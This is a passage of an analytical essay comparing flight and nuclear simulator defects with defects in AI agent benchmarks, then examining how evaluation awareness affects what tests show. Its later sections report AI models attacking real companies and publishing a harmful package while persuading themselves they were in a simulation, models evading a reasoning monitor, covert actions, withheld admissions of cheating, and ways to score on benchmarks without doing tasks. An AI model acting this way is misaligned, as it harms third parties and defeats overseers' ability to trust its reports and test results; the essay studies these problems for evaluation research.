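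The crosswind landing is the hardest case to decide. Some pilots may judge their height and sideways drift partly from the ground moving past the side window, perhaps without knowing it. The dark window could therefore cause a candidate to land badly, but a good landing is reassuring because the fault could only have made it harder.

The bulletin also contains a sample table that converts a failed system into a lower simulator level, which leads to a different result in this case. Under the table, losing the side view would reduce a Level C simulator to Level B. Part 60's task list for Level B includes circling approaches, if the simulator is specifically authorised for them, but allows landings only for the continuing training of pilots who already hold the qualification. A sponsor who followed the table mechanically could therefore permit circling approaches, which need the side window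 most, and refuse landing training to a new captain, although landings need it less. The agency says that strict use of the table will "usually" be adequate, but it urges sponsors to think about the task instead.

The examiner still has to decide how to judge the check ride as a whole. Passing the other two tasks supports a conclusion about those tasks only. The examiner can test the circling approach after the repair, but shouldn't treat it as passed on the basis of the other two.

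### The European approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies partly on simulator operators to monitor themselves. EASA's *ORA.FSTD.100 General* requires operators to monitor whether they follow the procedures they designed to keep the simulator's performance up to specification. They must monitor, among other things, the simulator's technical status, its logs and "defect deferral", the practice of leaving a known fault for later repair.

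European authorities also sort the faults they find into two classes of severity. In its replies to comments on the draft guidance, EASA reserved severity A, the more serious class, for departures from the simulator's qualification standard that may adversely affect training, testing and checking. One commenter had found it hard to tell a severity A fault from a "temporarily inoperative" system, which the draft put in class B. EASA agreed and rewrote the definitions.

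The phrase "may adversely affect" is broader than the American test of whether a task needs the broken part. Pilots can still complete a landing when the simulated crosswind is too weak, but the fault harms the test because poor pilots will pass. An authority could put that fault in severity A without first determining which component is broken. The American rule covers it under the bulletin's second question, if someone has noticed that the handling is wrong.

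Europe is also changing how it describes simulators. In a 2026 amendment to the aircrew rules, the European Commission defines a training device by the "capability signature" on its certificate. EASA says in its draft rules that new certificates will no longer give a type and level. It also sets out how to match signatures to the devices that training and testing require. For instance, manual flying exercises need controls whose forces change with the flight conditions, except on some simpler devices. Matching features to exercises in advance leaves the examiner with less to work out during the test. But a certificate describes a simulator in working order, so someone must still check the certificate against the list of faults.

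### What the rule assumes

The American rule protects the validity of a result only if examiners can separate one task from another. In a check ride the tasks follow each other, and a candidate who has just struggled with a dark window may begin the next approach late and flustered. The FAA partly acknowledges this, saying that a fault may make a simulator unsuitable for a check ride, or for a training session that imitates a whole airline flight, even though instructors could use it to teach each take-off or landing separately.

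The examiner also needs to know which parts each task depends on, because a list beside the simulator names only the broken part and not everything it affects. The FAA admits that its sample table covers very few of the possible combinations of faults and tasks. Some dependencies are obvious, such as a circling approach's dependence on a side window. Others pass through several systems, as when the condenser fault described earlier made a coolant leak harder to see.

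To catch faults, the eCFR text requires a functional check within the 24 hours before use, at least four inspections spread over the year, and every applicable test against aircraft data each year. The FAA normally repeats about 8 to 15 of those tests in its own annual evaluation. In its *part 60 QA*, which answers questions about the rule, the FAA adds that a session may run past the 24 hours after the check if it began within them.

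How long a fault can stay hidden depends on which check would reveal it. A dead screen should be noticed within a day, but a small error in how the aircraft responds to the rudder might not be found until the yearly test. If the simulator hosts two check rides a day, that error could affect about 700 results before anyone finds it. The examiners would still have followed the rule, because they did not "knowingly" use a defective simulator.

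### When the fault comes to light after the test

Part 60 governs the simulator and sets out no procedure for reopening a check that a pilot has already completed. It requires sponsors to keep two years of discrepancy records, including what was broken, what they did about it and when they corrected it. Those records may not show when a fault began, so an investigator would have to look for the last check in which the part demonstrably worked. The fault did not affect results from before that check, but results between that check and the fault's discovery are in doubt.

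In one case, India's aviation regulator acted on training that pilots had already completed. In March 2022 the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) inspected a Boeing 737 Max simulator used by the airline SpiceJet. The inspectors found that the stick shaker on the first officer's side didn't work, according to Airways' *SpiceJet grounds Boeing 737 MAX pilots*. A stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The Free Press Journal's *DGCA bars 90 SpiceJet pilots from flying 737 Max planes* cites media reports that the stick shaker had also been out of order when the airline's pilots trained there.

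The regulator barred 90 pilots from flying the Max and fined the airline one million rupees, then about $12,900. The regulator's chief said the pilots would "have to retrain successfully", as quoted in Rediff's *90 SpiceJet pilots barred from flying 737 Max planes* (2022). The fault affected many pilots at once because this was the only approved 737 Max simulator in India, according to Business Standard's *DGCA bars 90 SpiceJet pilots from operating Boeing 737 MAX* (2022).

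The Indian rule, as quoted in Webjosh's *90 SpiceJet pilots barred from MAXs*, is worded almost exactly like the first clause of the American one. Senior training pilots told the outlet that an inquiry would show whether anyone had failed to enter the fault in the defect log. The answer affects who deserves punishment, but the pilots had to retrain regardless, because their training had the same gap whether or not anyone knew about the fault.

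This precedent concerns training, and it doesn't transfer directly to tests. A training requirement is meant to ensure that a pilot has had a certain experience, and a pilot who has never felt the shaker hasn't had it, however skilled they are. A test result can still be partly valid despite the same fault. A first officer who recovered promptly without the shaker did something harder than the test intended, so the pass is good evidence that they can recognise a stall from other signs, but no evidence that they would respond correctly to the shaker. A fail would be weak evidence of anything, because the main warning was missing. If the captain's shaker worked normally, results from that seat may need no correction.

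### Barring tasks and testing whole scenarios

The FAA's rule starts from a list of broken parts, while the nuclear regulator relies more on running each examination scenario beforehand to check whether the simulator behaves properly, so the two methods miss different defects.

Barring tasks that rely on a broken part works well when the part failed that day, because staff check the flight simulator daily and the examiner sees the list of faults before starting. A nuclear scenario test may be weeks old by the time of the exam, and a part that has worn out since then doesn't trigger a new test.

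Running the scenario beforehand works better than checking the list for faults that spread. An examiner who relied on the list would see no connection between the condenser fault and a coolant leak, and would go ahead at the risk of a false fail. A trial run of the leak scenario could reveal the connection, although a candidate who did something unexpected could still reach a part of the model that nobody had tried.

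Aviation tests are better at catching readings that are right but late, such as the pressure gauge with the 40-second delay. Most of the FAA's required tests compare a recording over time with data from the aircraft, so a long delay in a flight instrument should be obvious. The nuclear checks on direction and alarms can miss such a delay. But the FAA's tests mainly cover how the aircraft flies, moves, looks and sounds. For other systems, such as hydraulics, the sponsor relies more on a pilot or another trained person to confirm that the simulation works like the aircraft, and that person could miss a slow gauge as easily as a nuclear expert.

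Checking for missing components and rehearsing the test are both poor at catching defects that help the candidate. For example, a stutter that gives away each inserted malfunction can go unnoticed because every component the task needs is present and the rehearsal goes as planned. A pilot who had used the simulator for years but had not seen the script would be more likely to notice the stutter.

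## Defects in AI agent sandboxes and their effect on scores

An AI benchmark's public issue tracker is the nearest equivalent to the log that airlines keep of a flight simulator's broken parts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a sandbox and a scorer, that developers use to measure and compare agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Before its release, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Even so, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of task defects within months, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

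A benchmark score combines results from sound and faulty tasks. People mostly use it to support claims about what an agent can do. False fails make these claims understate the agent's ability, false passes make them overstate it, and variation between runs can do either.

### What can go wrong at each step

A task's instructions may leave out a requirement that the scorer enforces. In one Terminal-Bench task, the scorer rejected any solution that changed even one byte of a database file, although the instructions never said that the file had to stay the same. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar contradictions in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction named the wrong data file. Another asked for a list of drugs as chemical-structure codes, but the scorer looked for drug names. Tu and colleagues think that people who have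 solved a task one way come to see their choices as obvious, and so forget to write them down.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which tool errors accounted for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. Some of the failures in the first group may still reflect the agent's ability, because a tool can also return an error when the agent misuses it, and an agent that hit a broken tool might have failed anyway. If the broken tool is part of the scaffold, the failure is fair evidence about the model and scaffold together but weak evidence about the model alone.

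Some tools depend on outside services. In WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, a limit on how often agents could request pages stopped them from completing tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting such interruptions and ending the test, so that testers don't record an outage as an agent's failure.

The environment can also change after release because it relies on software packages, web pages and online services that other people maintain. Buchanan and colleagues call this "task drift". Designers can prevent much of it by freezing everything at one version, which makes scores repeatable, but the sandbox then becomes less realistic as real systems change. Environments can also produce false passes. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory that the agent's code could reach.

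The simulated user can also cause errors. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, for mistakes by the simulated customer and other faults. They measured how often an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts, and concluded that task errors and ambiguities had caused this rate to be understated by nearly 50%. That estimate doesn't separate the customer's mistakes from the other faults, but the measure is very sensitive to an unreliable customer. If the customer spoils a random 5% of conversations, an agent that never makes a mistake will succeed five times in a row only 77% of the time. Evaluators can tell from a log of the conversation, but not from the final score, whether the customer or the agent got the booking number wrong.

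The simulated customer's language can also affect how an agent behaves. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) had six models play customers in English and in Chinese and found no clear difference in overall success. In retail tasks, however, one agent "collapsed", giving at least five nearly empty replies in a row without using tools, in 13% of conversations with Chinese-speaking customers and 6% with English-speaking ones. In airline tasks the pattern reversed, with 4% in Chinese and 10% in English. Applying the same language correction to both types of task would therefore make one set of results worse.

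Chen also translated the documents that this agent read. When only the tool descriptions were in Chinese, collapses fell from 9.8% to 0.7% and success rose by almost 10 percentage points. The English results came from an earlier batch of runs, so changes by the model's provider may explain part of the gain. None of these language settings is a defect, but it would be a mistake to compare scores from two settings and attribute the difference to the agents.

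Defects in scorers can make scores too low or too high. A bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points because its tests were not thorough enough. Some scorers also count a refusal as a failure. A refusal is fair evidence of how an agent tends to behave, but poor evidence of its ability.

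The table gives a typical defect of each kind at each step.

| Step | False fail | False pass | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Omits a requirement that the scorer enforces | Sets an impossible request that an agent can "pass" by doing nothing | Is ambiguous, so the agent reads it differently on each run |
| Tools | A necessary tool is missing or broken | A search tool can find published answers | An online service slows down at busy times |
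| Environment | Has too little memory or incompatible software | Contains answers within the agent's reach | Shares its network with other tests |
| Simulated user | Gives the wrong details | Volunteers facts the agent should have asked for | Behaves differently on each run |
| Scorer | Rejects correct work | Accepts incomplete or wrong work | A model acting as judge marks inconsistently |

### What audits have found

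Auditors can only find defects in the tasks they examine, so how they choose tasks affects whether they find errors that make scores too high or too low. One example is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair reported faults in open-source software. Its scorer runs hidden tests, mostly written by the programmers who made the original repair. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench tasks, each already reviewed by three experts.

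OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82 tasks:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function with a certain name that the task description never mentioned.
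- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. In one case the description covered a single fault, but the tests required repairs to three.
- The other 7 had various other problems.

These flaws mainly cause false fails, as expected in a sample of tasks that a strong model often failed. Tests that accept bad work are more likely to be among the tasks the model "solved", which OpenAI left out. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit gives no figure for the other 362 tasks. As evidence of false passes, Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without producing a correct repair.

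OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled the software release that introduced the option. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet the hidden requirement, so it can pass a faulty test that a capable programmer might fail.

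In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 286 broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken.

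This filter could detect tests that were too lenient or too strict. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Nobody inspected the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the totals don't include any defects the filter missed.

The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken and the other 482 were sound, that agent must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It might have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the hidden requirements, or memorized the original fixes. Since agents can pass broken tasks, deleting those tasks could lower an agent's score as well as raise it.

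Other audits cover more benchmarks in less depth. Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience, a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, and flaws documented in earlier research, then used it to assess ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity (whether agents succeed exactly when they have the skill being tested), and seven had problems with outcome validity (whether the scorer correctly identifies success). The reporting of results was inadequate for all ten.

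The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies. A missing version number therefore counts as much as a scorer that passes every agent, and the total does not show how inaccurate the benchmark's scores are. Zhu and colleagues measured that in separate experiments. They found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, without completing any task. Applying the checklist to a cybersecurity benchmark that was still in development reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

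Language models can do some of this checking. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which uses a model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and environment, and report contradictions. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, but this result doesn't show how many defects it missed.

BIXBench, a set of biology tasks in which experts had separately identified 24 problems, provided a better test of what the method misses. Five models together found 20 of the 24 (83.3%). The method costs less than $15 for 50 tasks. The experts' list may be incomplete, so it doesn't show how many of the models' additional warnings were wrong. Buchanan and colleagues compared their own AI-assisted audit with the final list of Terminal-Bench repairs. About 57% of the tasks the audit flagged were on the list, and it flagged 71% of the tasks on the list.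 The audit had helped to produce the list, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that audits benchmarks only for false passes, by searching for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and the paper sorts these flaws into eight classes. Four concern the boundary between agent and scorer: the two share an environment, the agent has unnecessary permissions, the scorer runs material that the agent controls, or the scorer relies on reports that the agent can alter. In a fifth class, the agent can reach the answers. The other three are crude text matching, gaps in the scorer's logic, and model judges that are vulnerable to manipulation by the text they are marking.

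BenchJack reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows how high false scores could be, but not how many published passes are false, because a flaw affects an agent's score only if the agent exploits it. If agents exploit flaws regardless of skill, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of ability.

Chen audited τ-bench's scorer, which computes the correct final state of the database by resetting it and running the reference solution, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the first result and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each conversation a second time after it ended, so it compared the reference solution's database with itself, and almost every conversation passed.

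The recorded success rate across 4,320 conversations was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction changed 1,244 passes to failures and no failures to passes.

Two simple checks would have revealed the problem: confirming that the scorer gives the same verdict when it scores a finished conversation twice, and confirming that it leaves the database unchanged. Chen tested a set of eight such checks by deliberately inserting faults into scorers, much as nuclear examiners insert malfunctions. The checks detected 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from a sound scorer. They did not transfer to a second benchmark because Chen could not reconstruct the correct final state from its records.

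### Memory, time and chance

A sandbox can be free of mistakes and still give different scores on different computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one scaffold and six resource settings. The strictest setting allowed each task exactly the resources in its specification and shut down any sandbox that exceeded them, even briefly, while the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and errors caused by the computing equipment fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

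Most of the drop in errors did not improve the score. When Anthropic's engineers tripled the resource allowance, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. This differs from the simulator that crashed at random, where capable people lost passes as often as anyone else. Beyond three times the allowance, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources made the tasks easier by letting the agent use methods that need a lot of memory.

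Whether a tight memory limit is a defect depends on the reference system. A failure caused by running out of memory is a fair prediction if the agent will work on a small computer, but the agent might succeed on a larger one. The limit's effect on scores also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points.

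Time limits can affect scores as much as memory limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across several models. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks on which agents repeatedly ran out of time. Agents lost time when the model provider responded slowly, or when several tests shared a network connection and had to wait for downloads.

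On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues also compared the same model in different scaffolds. Under the usual time limit, GPT-5.4's scores differed by 20 points between scaffolds, but the gap closed when they allowed more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The differences in the original scores therefore mostly reflected speed rather than problem-solving ability.

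Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service running the model was busier at some hours, but they did not measure this properly. They suggest repeating tests at different times and on different days. This helps with busy periods, but it won't correct a comparison in which one company always tests its agents on larger machines. The engineers advise scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

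Terminal-Bench's old resource limits were based on task authors' own resource use, which poorly predicts what an agent needs if it solves the problem another way. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's approach of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or excessively long outputs.

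### Why rankings change when every agent meets the same defect

A defect can change the ranking of agents even when every agent faces it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and on 20 of them the scorer rejects every solution. Agent A could solve 80 of the tasks, including 18 of the faulty ones. Agent B could solve 75, including 8 of the faulty ones. A scores 62 and B scores 67, so the weaker agent ranks first. The ranking reverses because A lost 10 more points than B, and its true lead was only 5.

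Faulty tasks aren't a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, so they will often affect agents unequally. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' audit identified for repair, 19 were hard. Repairing a hard task makes little difference to an agent that would fail it anyway. After the repairs, one agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before.

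Agents also differ in how they approach a task, so a resource setting can reverse the ranking of two models that could both solve it. In one Terminal-Bench task that requires a statistical calculation, some models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the sandbox shuts down before they write any code for the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and stay under the limit.

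The effect of false passes on agents' relative scores depends on the kinds of mistakes each agent makes. If a defect turned the same proportion of every agent's failures into passes, the gaps between scores would shrink, but the agents' order would stay the same. Chen's results show the effect of unequal proportions.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Share of true failures recorded as passes |
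|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

The defect hid database errors but not replies that omitted required information. Conversations that reached the maximum number of steps never went through the faulty part of the scorer. The defect therefore raised the scores of agents that mostly made database errors more than those of agents that gave incomplete replies or got stuck.

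After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third. It had led Qwen3.7-Plus by only 0.3 points, too little to establish a winner, but afterward trailed it by 8.8 points. The new top two agents are 1.2 points apart, so it is still unclear which is best. Chen used 30 tasks and obtained all four models through one provider, so the corrected order may not hold for other tasks or providers.

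When many agents have similar scores, even an uncommon defect can change their ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that weak tests in SWE-bench Verified made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong, although agents passed without a correct fix on only about 5% of tasks.

### When a defective benchmark can still be useful

A sandbox defect leaves two agents in the right order if the difference between the points they lose to it is smaller than the gap between their true scores. The benchmark then has relative validity, like a driving simulator in which everyone drives too fast by about the same amount.

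The best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, where Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original version and on one with nearly a third of the tasks repaired. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points in some cases, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Even extensive defects therefore don't necessarily change a ranking much.

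The correlation is less reassuring for someone choosing between the two leading agents, because the 19 agents included some very weak ones that almost any test would rank below the strong ones. A difference of three places also matters a lot near the top of a table. The result is evidence that agents near the top of the original ranking were generally better than those near the bottom, but only weak evidence that the first agent was better than the third.

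An inaccurate score can also help developers check whether an update has damaged an agent. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) give the example of a model that loses 20 points on a test after a change to its training data. The drop is informative even if the test is faulty, provided the test hasn't changed. But a sandbox that depends on outside software may have changed. In Terminal-Bench, 43% of the faulty tasks had drifted. Developers can check for this by rerunning the reference solution. If it now fails too, the sandbox is probably the cause.

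Score trends over several years are also harder to interpret near the top of the scale. An agent that solved every task in SWE-bench Verified except the 82 that OpenAI found flawed would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a later slowdown could have meant that agents were running out of sound tasks rather than improving more slowly. Further gains might also have come from agents remembering the answers.

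On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if agents had at first failed all 249 broken tasks and later passed every one, those tasks would account for only 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points came from tasks that the audit did not find to be broken. The score therefore rose even after allowing for the known defects, although the size of the rise is uncertain. Memorized solutions could still explain part of the remaining rise, but OpenAI found fewer signs of memorization than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix.

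## What an agent's behaviour shows when the test looks artificial

Benchmark scores mostly support capability claims, about what an agent can do. Developers and governments also make propensity claims, about what an agent tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would finish the job sooner. Results from a sandbox that looks artificial can still support a capability claim while failing to support a propensity claim.

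The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to break into its most protected part. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The network had no real users and none of the clutter of a working company, so the models could easily have guessed that it was a test, but that guess would not have helped them break in. A known configuration error weakens the capability claim more, because it let the models reach protected services without first getting past the outer machines. Their success is therefore good evidence that they can carry out the later stages of the attack, but weaker evidence that they can carry out the whole attack. Interpreting a failure would depend more on whether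 the model believed it was being tested, since a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could hold back on purpose.

The same runs provide almost no evidence that either model would attack a real company without being told to. AISI had told the models to attack, and a model might attack a network it believes is fake but leave a real one alone. To support a claim about propensity, a sandbox must also make the agent believe the situation is real, or at least act as it would in a real one. This further kind of fidelity is close to what some writers on nuclear simulators called psychological fidelity.

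### Why suspicion of a test matters

Four premises support the conclusion that an agent's conduct in an artificial-looking test doesn't show what it would do in earnest:

1. The propensity claim is about situations in which the agent's actions have real effects.
2. The agent took the test for a test.
3. The agent acted differently because of this.
4. Nobody knows the effect well enough to correct for it.

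The first premise is false for some claims, such as the claim that an agent obeys the limits in its instructions. Those limits apply in a test too, so an agent that breaks them there has disobeyed.

People often accept the second premise because the agent wrote that its environment looked fake. The third premise needs separate evidence, because a model can write this without acting on it. It can also respond to signs that the environment is fake without mentioning them. A model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is probably in a test, and behave no differently, just as a learner driver may drive as usual while knowing that the passenger is an examiner.

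As for the fourth premise, it helps to know even the direction of the effect. The likelihood ratio can show why, if it now compares a model that would attack real systems with one that wouldn't. Suppose that in a test which neither model suspects, the dangerous model attacks in 50% of runs and the safe one in 2%, by mistake. Suspicion might then prevent 90% of attacks by both models, or it might turn 20% of their clean runs into attacks because nothing seems to be at stake. (All these rates are invented.)

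| Effect of suspicion | Dangerous model attacks | Safe model attacks | Ratio for an attack | Ratio for a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 25 | 0.51 |
| Prevents 90% of attacks | 5% | 0.2% | 25 | 0.95 |
| Turns 20% of clean runs into attacks | 60% | 21.6% | 2.8 | 0.51 |

If models behave better when they suspect a test is artificial, an attack is as strong a warning as it would be without the suspicion, but a run without an attack gives almost no reassurance. If the suspicion instead leads them to assume they may attack any target, an attack is much weaker evidence of danger, and a run without one is still as reassuring as before.

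A harmful act in a test is some evidence against an agent, even if the agent believed the situation was fake. Language models sometimes mistake real situations for fake ones, so a model that attacks whatever it considers fake will sometimes attack something real. People hardly ever make this mistake, which is largely why nobody suspects a person of murder for shooting strangers in a video game. The model's stated belief may also be an excuse for the act rather than its cause. Even so, the rate of attacks in the test doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use.

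### What gives a test away

Some clues that a test is artificial are things the designers left out, such as old files, half-finished emails or colleagues. Others are errors, such as an impossible date or a web page bug that the owners of a real site would have fixed.

Simulated users can also reveal that a test is artificial. In many harnesses, the simulated user answers every question from the agent with the same message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model sometimes recognised this message as automated.

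Real details can also show an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and taken some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Models also see clues that aren't there. GPT-6 Astra claimed that a file's digital fingerprint was one character too short and therefore fake, but Souly and colleagues counted the characters and found the right number. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's model Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on a computer's clock as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The date was correct, but it may have looked wrong because a model's training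 text ends some time before anyone uses the model. In that case, better simulation wouldn't have removed the suspicion.

### A real network described as a simulation

Irregular, an outside company, built hacking exercises in which Anthropic's models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models, including Mythos 5, were on the open internet. This sandbox was therefore more real than its description, whereas the known danger with sandboxes is that they look less real than the systems they imitate.

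Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents:

- Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and, in four runs, attacked a real company of the same name. It recognised each time that the company was real. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
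- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into a real company's system. It later concluded that the system was real and stopped.

At the time, Anthropic said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure in the models' own dispositions. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now found that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever reading of the evidence let the task continue. It also reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

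### How researchers find out what a model believes

One method is to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic's researchers cut off the record of Mythos 5's run at many points, inserted this question, and sampled the model's answers. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 actions later, only about 15% did, although signs that the network was real had kept accumulating.

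The answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. In one comparison, 13% acknowledged possible harm when researchers asked an ordinary question, and 27% did when researchers described it as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. In a separate study, AISI found that models that cheated in tests did not reliably admit it when asked.

Evaluators can instead show a model finished transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Leading models have done little better than chance on some carefully simulated coding work. But this method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may never have considered the question while working.

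Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but something about the long run kept it from doing so. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, during a stretch in which it was actively debating whether the system was real.

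A second method is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related habit, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. A model can do this without thinking that the situation is fake.

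Counts like these depend on how people search the text. Souly and colleagues' tools sometimes missed GPT-6 Astra's remarks about a simulation when analysing whole transcripts, so the researchers began to assess each message separately. The counts also leave out anything the model didn't write. Forkast reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade a monitor that read its reasoning, the monitor caught less than 11% of the cases it should have, compared with nearly all for the model's predecessor. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to hide. The findings make an absence of remarks about a simulation less reassuring, though they don't show that the model hides its suspicions unprompted.

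A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. The difference in the second test is small, and the first tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

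### Whether the belief changes the behaviour

None of these methods shows that a belief affected what a model did. To find that out, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) examined how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. The researchers had trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that the user needs. In tests, the training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment, so the researchers intervened on that reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the models were aware of a test and more common when they were not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came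 from the models recognising tests, in which case the 0.4% would understate how often o3 acts covertly when it does not recognise a test.

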